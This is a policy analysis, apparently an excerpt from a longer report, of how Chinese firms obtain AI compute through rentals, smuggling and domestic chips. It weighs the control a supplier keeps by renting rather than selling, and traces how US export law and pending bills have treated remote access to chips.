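A company that loses one source of compute will look for another, so closing a channel reduces China's total by less than the channel supplied. A simple model gives an idea of how much less. Let *L* be the compute lost in the first year, *S<sub>j</sub>* the present size of each channel that stays open, and *g<sub>j</sub>* the proportion by which it can grow that year in response. The amount replaced is

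$$R = \min\left(L,\ \sum_j g_j S_j\right)$$

*L* differs for rentals and smuggling because a customer loses all of its rented compute at once when a rental ends, while an end to smuggling stops only new arrivals and leaves the chips already in China working. For smuggling, *L* and *S* are therefore one year's supply, about 400,000 H100-equivalents, midway between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's figures for 2025. Rentals are 890,000 H100-equivalents in third countries and 130,000 in the United States. Chinese production and licensed imports stay the same, because new factories take years to build and the US and Chinese governments decide how many foreign chips may enter China.

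The first assumption is that substitution is slow and each channel that remains open can grow by a quarter. The second is that substitution is fast, smuggling and third-country rentals can double, and American cloud companies accept every Chinese customer that applies.

| What closes | Compute lost | Replaced, slow | Net loss, slow | Replaced, fast | Net loss, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-country rentals | 890,000 | 130,000 | 760,000 | 890,000 | 0 |
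| All rentals | 1,020,000 | 100,000 | 920,000 | 400,000 | 620,000 |
| Smuggling | 400,000 | 260,000 | 140,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Smuggling and all rentals | 1,420,000 | 0 | 1,420,000 | 0 | 1,420,000 |

The effect of closing third-country rentals depends almost entirely on whether American data centres accept the displaced Chinese customers. China would lose about a quarter of its compute if they accepted none, and nothing after the move if they accepted all. Accepting all of them would require room for 890,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the 9 million that King counts as rentable worldwide. Tenants could ease the shortage of space by swapping places. For example, a European company could take over the servers that ByteDance leaves in Johor, and ByteDance could take that company's place in Virginia.

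Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the doubling in the second assumption is not extreme. Closing rentals might also help smugglers find chips. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and some buyers may be less careful than the operators about where the chips go. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of the Center's report, told Rogelberg that the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia will probably push smuggling networks towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

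Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) uses a more detailed model and also finds that closing several channels together has a large effect. It compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. It estimates that enforcing controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdrawing the H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times, leaving China with half the compute it would otherwise have had.

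Licensing decisions can matter as much as enforcement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling. It put the ratio at less than 4 if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips. Older chips are useful too. Another IFP analysis found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

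### Shortage and strong models

Chinese developers keep producing good models despite having so little compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly matched the latest American models in July 2026. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but far behind them in chips and cloud infrastructure.

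A single training run needs only a small part of a country's compute. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days takes about 64,000 B200s, or 147,000 H100-equivalents, which is 5% of ChinaTalk's total for China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly argues that China can gather enough chips to match the largest American runs even though it has far fewer overall. CSIS expects this to become much harder by 2030, when a single leading model may require millions of chips.

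A country with five times as much compute can make more training attempts, run more experiments and serve more users. The shortage should therefore be easier to see in how many strong models Chinese developers train, and how widely they can offer them, than in the quality of their best model. Kimi K3 is good evidence that at least one Chinese developer could get enough compute for a strong model, but Chinese developers could still have less compute than they want.

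It is also unclear whose chips Moonshot used. The Next Web treats K3 as proof that Chinese companies can still use Blackwells legally, whereas the White House official also accused Moonshot of obtaining chips illegally. If either is right, the controls didn't stop Moonshot from using restricted chips, so K3's quality is no evidence that chips don't matter. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found "fingerprints" of Blackwells in Chinese models. Such traces might identify the type of chip, but they can't distinguish smuggling from rental, because a Blackwell does the same arithmetic in China as it does abroad.

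Prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI lists one Chinese broker whose chips sold for $230 million when the manufacturer's price was about $180 million, and another whose chips sold for $103 million when the manufacturer's price was about $50 million. Buyers who had enough chips would not pay premiums of 28% and 106% for machines without a warranty. Companies have also flown hard drives to Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily get the same chips at home.

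China's government restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025. The restriction is only weak evidence that Chinese AI companies were not desperate for compute, because officials had different aims from the companies that wanted the chips. The government may have accepted a shortage for a few years to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a larger market.

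Chinese developers can also reach foreign users without supplying any compute, and many do so by publishing their models' weights for others to run. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services gives these models a platform to spread. A developer that publishes its weights can use its scarce chips for training and for users at home. Controls on shipments and remote access barely affect foreign use of these models, because the company running them need not be Chinese.

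### Efficiency

Better software gets more out of each chip. DeepSeek-V3 uses a fraction of its parameters for each token, so training it took about an eighteenth of the arithmetic needed for a model of the same size that uses all of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, since the model that uses all its parameters would probably perform better.

Headline savings in GPU use often apply to only part of a company's work. According to *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, Alibaba achieved the 82% cut by letting many models share the same chips. The researchers had found that 17.7% of the GPUs in Alibaba's model marketplace served only 1.35% of requests, because each rarely used model had chips reserved for it. If the 82% applies to those chips, the saving across the marketplace is about 15%, which is useful but does not make up for losing a cluster.

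More efficient methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so controls can delay a particular capability but probably can't prevent it permanently. Efficiency does much less to close the gap between the best Chinese and American models, because American developers can read the same papers and use the methods on more chips. It would do more if Chinese developers found methods that the Americans didn't learn about or didn't adopt.

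### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of problems to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. To do this, it needs an account with the stronger model's developer, which supplies the compute to generate the answers.

Suppose a Chinese developer collects a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each and uses them to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size:

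$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{10} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 1/1,500 of the computing used to pre-train V3, and INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta could do it in under 20 minutes. At $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $250,000. Neither a ban on chip exports nor a ban on renting data centres would prevent this.

American developers can close an account when its user asks suspiciously many questions, but customers can hide behind resellers. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on "transfer stations", services that resell access to Anthropic's Claude models. These services advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao and elsewhere. Most of their customers probably want a cheap chatbot, which makes it harder to spot the few who are collecting training data.

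Distillation works best when the student model is already good. The 20 minutes are in addition to the weeks it takes to pre-train that model, and a model trained to imitate another is unlikely to surpass it. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build the better model first. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation and the chip controls among the reasons Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay is due to each measure.

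### Chinese-made chips

Chinese companies can use Huawei's chips without a US export licence or a foreign cloud provider. By ChinaTalk's figures, an Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's computing power and a third of a B200's. Jensen Huang argues that this gap hardly matters because developers can use more chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him asking why China can't just combine 4 or 10 times as many.

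China can do so up to a point. Matching the 64,000 B200s in the earlier example would take about 190,000 Ascend 910Cs if the two chips were equally efficient, so one training run would use 29% of all the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. The 910Cs would probably be less efficient, because using more chips means passing more data between them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia's links between chips are more than ten times as fast as the standard connection on the 910C. Huawei has since built a faster link, but it is less than half as fast as Nvidia's.

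Huawei probably can't raise production quickly, because its Ascend chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. In the short run, a Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia therefore has to outbid other Chinese companies for the same chips. Over several years, its money could help pay for new factories. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from American restrictions in this way.

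Remote access could have the opposite effect. A company that can rent Blackwells has less reason to put up with Huawei's software, and Huawei loses a demanding customer that would have helped improve that software. This is the best argument for letting Chinese companies rent, but it depends on how much a lack of customers is holding Huawei back. If memory and manufacturing equipment are the bottlenecks, extra demand for Huawei's chips will mostly raise prices.

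Rhodium forecasts that, with strict enforcement, the American advantage in compute will rise to 17 times by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but fall to 5 times if it grows fast. If Chinese companies can rent through American cloud providers instead, the advantage in 2030 will be 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth. Strict controls therefore leave the United States further ahead in both cases, unless the controls themselves cause the faster growth. The advantage would then be 5 times, the same as with rentals and slow growth.

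## What control a supplier keeps by renting instead of selling

If the United States is going to supply China with some computing power, renting it out may be safer than selling chips. A supplier that rents can find out who the customer is, see how much computing the customer does, limit that amount and end access. The chips also stay where the customer can't resell them, take them apart or install them on a military base. If the supplier sold the chips instead, it would lose nearly all of this control on delivery.

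### How the argument developed

The argument that suppliers keep some control by renting began as a reason not to ban rentals. In May 2023, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised against restricting cloud services for users in China, because a ban didn't look feasible and might do harm. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, which CSET later submitted to BIS, said a ban would probably drive customers to foreign providers, make China self-sufficient sooner, and cause the United States to lose visibility into Chinese AI work. CSET also thought that few Chinese companies would want to rent from American providers while the gap in computing power between China and the rest of the world stayed small. Rentals now supply a large part of China's compute, so that part of the case is out of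 date.

Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an exporter can't take chips back or control their use, while a cloud customer gets only "point-in-time compute power" that the provider can shut off at any stage. They still wanted to regulate rentals by requiring providers to identify anyone using more than a set amount of compute and report high-risk customers to the government.

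Heim and Egan (2023) compared the two kinds of control in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which they sent to BIS in December 2023. They recommended refusing large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List but not yet to China as a whole. They thought the United States could wait because American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, so the government would learn how dangerous those models were and could then cut off Chinese customers quickly. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which they wrote with six others, called oversight by cloud providers a more precise alternative to chip export controls. It also warned that many countries would have to take part, or AI work would move to places with less oversight.

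In August 2025, after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued for giving China remote access to chips instead of selling them. This would bring in money twice, when Nvidia sold the chips to an American cloud company and when that company rented them out. A few weeks later, Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compared chips to generators. It said that a generator's maker can't control what the owner powers with it, while a utility company keeps control of the supply and price of electricity.

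US policy then moved in almost the opposite direction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted mixed signals in February, when new licences had reopened H200 sales to China while interest in restricting cloud access was growing in Congress. By late November the government had approved H200 sales and restricted rentals. Jensen Huang, who wants Nvidia's chips to reach Chinese customers through both sales and rentals, told the Senate in December that the old policy on remote access "had wisdom in it", according to IANS.

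### A cluster cut off after one year

Suppose two Chinese companies each use 10,000 B200s with a working life of five years. One company has bought its chips and the other rents. After one year, the US government decides that neither should have any more American computing power. If *t* is the time already used and *L* the life of the chips, the share of chip-years left is

$$1 - \frac{t}{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{5} = \frac{4}{5}$$

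The buyer keeps all of that, while the renter loses it unless they have a five-year lease that the host honours. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the chips run at 40% of their peak rate.

| | Bought | Rented, access ended | Rented, host honours a five-year lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing before the decision | 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
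| Computing still to come | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | None | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Models already trained | Kept | Kept | Kept |

In one year, this cluster can train about 85 models of DeepSeek-V3's size, and the renter keeps them all after the cut-off. Larger runs are interrupted. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 21 months, so a buyer would finish it nine months after the cut-off, while a renter would be left with an unfinished model. If the renter has saved a copy at home, it can continue training on other chips.

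The buyer keeps somewhat less than four fifths of the value, because competitors will have newer chips by then. If each year of a chip's use is worth a third less than the year before, the last four of five years account for about 62% of the total value. The buyer also has to find spare parts.

At the prices in Datasection's Osaka contract, 10,000 B200s cost about $540 million to buy and $270 million a year to rent. A renter that loses access after a year has therefore spent half as much as a buyer, and can offer the remaining half of the purchase price to another host or to a smuggler.

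Nvidia's recent change of mind about the H200 shows the limits of stopping sales. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China, although the government had approved the sales. Any H200s that have already arrived will keep working, whereas a supplier renting them out could have switched them all off.

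### Who can switch off the chips

Only the data centre's operator can end a rental. In the second part of its 2023 analysis, CSET gave the example of a French company's data centre in Indonesia that serves customers in China. The US government had no control over the service unless "U.S. persons" (American citizens, residents or companies) helped to sell it. CSET expected that foreign providers might take Americans off their China sales teams.

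Egan and Heim had less reason to worry about this in 2023, because most cloud providers were American. But most of the chips that Chinese companies now rent are outside the United States. American companies run some of the data centres that house these chips, including Oracle's in Johor. Even so, CSET notes that a separately established foreign subsidiary of an American company did not count as a US person, although its American managers did.

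Washington can threaten to withhold future chips from a foreign host, and the November 2026 rule relies partly on that threat. It should work well on an operator that plans to expand and less well on one that already has all the chips it needs. If *p* is the probability that the US government orders a cut-off and *h* the probability that the host obeys, the share of the chips' life that the renter can expect to lose is

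$$p \times h \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{L}\right)$$

If *p* is 50%, *h* is 70% and the decision comes after one year, the result is 28%, compared with 80% if the cut-off were certain. These probabilities are made up, but a government that rents out chips because it expects to be able to take them back should have a rough estimate of the real ones.

Long contracts also weaken RAND's argument that renting gives a supplier more chances to negotiate. RAND counts each renewal as a chance, and says that buyers replace the chips they own only every three or four years. The argument holds for monthly rentals, but the Southeast Asian contracts that Tan describes run for five to seven years. On these figures, a buyer has to return to its American supplier sooner than a renter has to renew.

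An early-termination clause can make up for a long lease term. Datasection kept the right to cancel if US rules tighten. In July, the law firm Freshfields advised data-centre companies in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) to review existing and future contracts with such rules in mind. A supplier keeps more control under a seven-year lease that the host must end on a government's order than under a one-year lease that no outside party can end early.

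Finally, the government has to be willing to act. For years BIS did not use its power to put conditions on remote use, and meanwhile Chinese tenants got as much out of their rented chips as owners would have. The possibility of a cut-off is unlikely to have kept these customers in line, because nobody had told them what would make them lose access. Heim and Egan did suggest a trigger, the discovery of serious risks in the next generation of American models, but the government acted four months after a Chinese company had released a model nearly as good as the American ones.

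### Watching the customer and limiting its use

Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor workloads. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, they have also had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they know with the government. The government therefore cannot be assumed to learn everything a provider could see.

Heim and Egan had argued that the most important customers would be easy to spot. They proposed watching for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would need about 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at 2023 cloud prices. A supplier could identify a customer that size from billing records alone. But DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington in early 2025, took only about a thirtieth of that compute, so its training run would have fallen well below the threshold.

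They saw part of this problem. They wanted providers to report smaller uses too, as regional totals every six months, because a sudden rise could mean that customers were splitting up large jobs. It could also mean that Chinese companies were sending small jobs abroad to free chips at home for training. In that case, a regulator who looked only at the rented machines would see nothing worrying, even though the rental had made a large training run in China possible.

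According to RAND, cloud access also makes it much harder for customers to pass computing power to unauthorised parties. Sharing a password is easier than moving a server, but a provider can cancel the password, while a seller has no such control over a server it has sold. The provider has to discover the sharing first, though, and it may keep a customer's identity private even when it knows it, as Datasection has done.

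A government can cap sales as well as rentals. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes selling China a limited number of chips that match the quality of the best Chinese ones, so that America's total computing power stays ahead by a fixed margin. But sold chips accumulate. If China bought 100,000 chips a year and each lasted five years, it would have 500,000 in use by the end of the fifth year. With a cap of 100,000 rented chips, it would still have no more than 100,000, and the government could lower the cap. However, someone would have to add up what each customer rents from every provider, or a company could rent 100,000 chips from each of five providers.

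The strongest advantage of renting is that a tenant can't physically take the chip away, as long as the operator is independent of the tenant and honest about where its chips are. US officials suspect that the operator Megaspeed did not meet these conditions.

### Intelligence from hosting a rival's work

A government that can look into a data centre could learn when a Chinese developer starts a large training run, months before the model appears. It could also learn how much computing power Chinese companies have. Public estimates of how much they rent are very uncertain, and better numbers would help officials decide on export licences.

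Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. The customers most worth watching are also the most likely to avoid American providers. Many Chinese developers publish their weights and describe their methods, so anyone can study the finished models without spying on a data centre. The intelligence therefore mainly adds early warning and an accurate count, and a reporting requirement might provide both more openly.

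Watching tenants also conflicts with cutting them off. When the government ends a tenant's access, it loses whatever it was learning from that tenant, so intelligence agencies that value the information will argue for waiting. If tenants learn that someone is watching, they will leave on their own.

### Leverage and retaliation

Tan argues that the government can use cloud controls only once. In his account, using them early gains a little time but leaves nothing to threaten when Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. However, the controls lose force over time, which weakens the case for waiting. Chinese developers take home more models every month, and Chinese chipmakers are expanding. The government can also apply the controls selectively by granting licences to some tenants and refusing others.

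Supporters of controls claim that rentals also weaken the leverage from chip sales. In 2025 the Trump administration used its power over export licences to help keep Chinese rare earth minerals flowing to the United States. They argue that ending rentals would make these licences more valuable in negotiations, because a Chinese company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less need for an inferior chip that Washington offers with conditions. The effect is probably limited, because Beijing has been pressing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and, Tan reports, was unenthusiastic about the offer of H200s.

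China can retaliate against export controls. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Partly in response to this and partly in response to American tariffs, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. Both governments then withdrew their measures under a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American arms manufacturers need.

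This argument applies to new controls of any kind, whether the US refuses chip sales or ends rentals. But it is especially relevant to the claim that renting is safe because access can end at any time. A US government that fears for its supply of magnets may decide not to end access. In the formula above, Chinese retaliation lowers *p*.

### Chinese chips, host countries and Nvidia's software

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American-designed chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. Jensen Huang made the same case to Congress in December 2026, writing that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying, "Winning the AI race = market share."

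The mechanism they have in mind is CUDA, software that Nvidia has refined for nearly two decades. Engineers who have written programs for CUDA find it expensive to switch to another company's chips, so they are likely to buy from Nvidia again. Just Security accepts that CUDA helps Nvidia keep customers but denies that this effect lasts. Anthropic first trained its models on Nvidia chips and now does most of its computing on Amazon's and Google's, and Google DeepMind has moved to Google's own. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Chinese chips, and Huawei is investing in ways to make CUDA work with other hardware.

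The American examples give slightly less support to Just Security's argument than it needs. Anthropic and Google could leave Nvidia because they had large numbers of good alternative chips, which Chinese developers lack. The examples do show that software alone won't keep a determined customer from switching. For now, Chinese developers stay on American hardware mostly because there aren't enough Chinese chips.

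The argument about reliance on American software gives no reason to prefer sales to rentals. An engineer who rents an Nvidia chip in Jakarta writes for CUDA just as one who owns a chip in Shanghai would, and Egan and Heim had already named this reliance as a benefit of cloud access. Nvidia gets paid for the chip either way. RAND's second stream of income is less certain, because it goes to the United States only if the company renting out the chips is American. INF Tech, for example, pays its rent to Indosat, an Indonesian company.

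Host countries have money at stake as well. Tan cites forecasts that the Southeast Asian data-centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and notes that large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Checking customers costs operators money and loses them business, and governments resent American rules about data centres in their own countries. If the burden grows too heavy, operators might buy Chinese chips instead, though China currently has few to export.

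To rent chips out safely, a host must check its tenants, report on them and evict them when Washington asks, and it will lose some of the same customers it would lose under a ban. American cloud companies might also try to escape these duties. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, the companies could transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners, which would leave Washington with less control than before.

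### When renting is less risky than selling

For the same chips in the same numbers, renting is seldom riskier than selling, and how much safer it is depends on the details.

| | Renting is clearly less risky | Renting is little or no safer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Independent of its tenant, and within reach of a government prepared to act | Dependent on one tenant, or beyond Washington's reach |
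| Contract | Short, or the host must end it on a government's order | Five to seven years with no such clause |
| Customer | The government knows who it is and how much it rents in total | Signs through shell companies, or rents from several hosts at once |
| Main use | Serving users, who need the chips every day | Training, after which the customer has its model |
| Main danger | Secret military use or study of the hardware | The trained model itself |

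In practice, the rented and sold chips are usually different. Chinese companies rent Blackwells abroad, while the most powerful Nvidia chip that Washington has approved for sale to them is the H200. A B200, which is a Blackwell chip, has about 2.3 times the H200's computing power, so it does as much computing in 26 months as an H200 does in a five-year life. Some may prefer Blackwell rentals to H200 sales because rentals can be stopped, but the renter will get less computing from each chip than the buyer only if the rental ends within about two years.

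## Why renting out computing power was not an export under US law

Chinese companies could lawfully rent Blackwell chips that they could not lawfully buy because US export law covers the movement of items, and BIS had decided years earlier that renting out computers does not move an item. The Export Administration Regulations require licences for certain exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. An export sends an item out of the United States, physically or electronically. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes its end user or use within the same foreign country.

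The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. When an operator in Jakarta lets a Shanghai company use its chips, the company uses them, but the operator received them and still has them. A lawyer could argue that this is an in-country transfer, since such a transfer can happen without the item moving, but the definition of an end user counts against that argument.

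### The advisory opinions

BIS issues advisory opinions, which are written answers to people who ask how the regulations apply to a particular set of facts. In an opinion dated 13 January, it answered five questions about cloud computing and "grid" computing, an older way of pooling machines (BIS, 2009). It concluded that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

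BIS made some exceptions. A provider that sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals for using the system, would be exporting those items. An American provider would also need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles in certain countries. BIS added that Treasury Department sanctions might require a separate licence. US law therefore already had ways to restrict services outside the ordinary controls on goods.

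The questioner also asked who exports the results of a computation. BIS answered that the provider isn't the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But a customer abroad can't be the exporter, since the regulations define an exporter as someone in the United States. This was a technicality in 2009, but today the result might be the weights of an advanced model, which a company in Beijing downloads from rented machines in Virginia. The opinion leaves it unclear who would be legally responsible for that download.

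BIS had restricted remote use before. A licence exception called APP let companies export certain computers without individual licences, as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. In the 2009 opinion, BIS kept this condition for individual machines but dropped it for clouds in which jobs move among many machines and nobody can tell who is using which. That reasoning applies much better to a shared cloud than to the cluster Datasection agreed to build in Sydney for one customer. BIS also warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, so it could probably have treated dedicated clusters differently without contradicting itself.

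BIS lists a second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dated 11 January 2011. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. BIS concluded that a cloud provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign employees who maintain the systems that store customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) was critical and argued that the reasoning of the 2009 opinion fit poorly with the usual idea of an export.

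BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the position from machines to finished software. A company wanted to let foreign customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS replied that this was not an export of software, because the customer only sends data and gets processed data back. Foreign government agencies could therefore use, on an American server, some encryption programs that they would have needed a licence to download. BIS conceded that there "may be export of technology" in the exchange, a remark that became relevant to AI models twelve years later.

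### Buying and renting the same chips

The opinions were already old when BIS began controlling AI chips in 2022. At first, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in a country the controls did not cover. BIS closed that route in October 2023 with the headquarters test, which depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent company is based.

BIS applied the headquarters test to companies that bought chips but not to companies that rented them. Suppose that in 2025 a Shanghai company wanted to train a model on 1,000 B200s in Johor. If its Malaysian subsidiary ordered them, the seller needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. If a Malaysian-owned operator ordered them, the seller needed no licence, and the operator could then rent all 1,000 to the Shanghai company for the same training. For a Chinese company that only wanted to train models, the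 main effect of the test was that it had to rent chips instead of buying them. BIS could not have attached conditions to the operator's purchase without first requiring a licence for it.

### Customer checks, country limits and licence conditions

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a way to regulate American cloud companies without treating their service as an export. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers, which are also the legal basis for many sanctions. US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department would have been able to restrict accounts from particular people or countries.

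The proposal was not yet final when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. Even a final rule would not have covered INF Tech's lease in Jakarta, because Indosat is an Indonesian company renting out its own servers. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, is much weaker than that proposal. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

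The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, limited the supply of chips for rent. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, exempted many sales to 18 close allies and the smallest orders, and set a limit for most other countries. Each could import a total of about 790 million TPP through 2027. Divided by the TPP of an H100, that comes to

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

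Operators that met BIS's security conditions could install more chips than the limits allowed. Chinese companies now rent roughly 890,000 H100-equivalents in third countries, so limits of this size would have made such rentals much scarcer. However, INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells would have fitted easily under Indonesia's limit.

The rule controlled a model's weights only if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the developer had not published the weights. This would have done little to stop Chinese companies from training abroad, since a model like DeepSeek-V3 falls far below that threshold and its weights are public.

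Companies were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, though some accounts say the administration rescinded it at the time of the May 2025 announcement.

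On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on training AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other D:5 countries. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that giving such companies access to advanced chips could trigger a licence requirement under the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the regulations. These controls depend on who will use an item and for what, not only on the item itself. A chip seller or an American cloud company could need a licence if it knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained lawful, so the guidance probably changed few rentals, but it linked the sale of a chip to what the buyer's customers who rent it would do with it.

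### Conditions on H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made some chip sales to China easier, but set more conditions on remote use than before. It offered case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000. For each chip model, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment.

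The exporter has to give BIS a list, obtained from the buyer or another party to the deal, of the buyer's intended IaaS customers that are located in China or seven other countries or have an ultimate parent there. It must also certify that no military user or blacklisted company will get remote access to the chips. BIS could require this without claiming that remote access is an export, because shipping the chips to China is an export and these are conditions of the licence to ship them.

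If the buyer rents out the chips, the conditions extend to the models trained on them. Neither the buyer nor its tenants may give a prohibited party access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips, or transfer the weights to anyone not named in the licence application without BIS's permission. Taken literally, that would prohibit a tenant from publishing its weights. It's not clear that BIS intended this ban, or how an American exporter could enforce it.

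The policy also made the headquarters test look odd. Alibaba could hope for a licence to import H200s into Hangzhou, but if its Singapore subsidiary ordered the same chips, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial. Yet Alibaba could rent the much faster B200 in Malaysia without a licence.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Several members of Congress wanted to give BIS clear authority over remote use. In September 2024, the House passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152. The bill covered remote use of items on the Commerce Control List, which identifies specifically controlled goods, software and technology, when that use might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, such as the training of certain dangerous AI models. The Senate did not pass the bill before that Congress ended.

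Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, whose sponsors include the Republican David McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden. In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), Wyden said that foreign countries should not be able to "end-run export bans on American technology" by using servers over the internet.

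Both bills would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, but neither would itself prohibit any rental. BIS would have to write the rules. The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* gives BIS much more discretion than the Senate text does.

| | House, H.R. 2683 | Senate, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
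| Users | Any foreign person | "Foreign persons of concern" |
| Means of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |

The House definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The wording is odd because it describes the user's access, and users rarely train a model through negligence. The drafters may have been thinking of a cloud company that carelessly accepts a customer it should have refused.

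The Senate definition of users may be too narrow for the rentals that prompted the bill. By IAPS's account, a "foreign person of concern" is the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an organisation located or headquartered in one of those countries, or a person subject to its jurisdiction. Hong Kong and Macau are also covered. IAPS mentions no parent companies. The Singaporean shell company that Alibaba reportedly uses is neither located nor headquartered in China, so BIS would have to show that it is subject to Chinese jurisdiction. Under the headquarters test, BIS would only have to trace the shell's ultimate parent.

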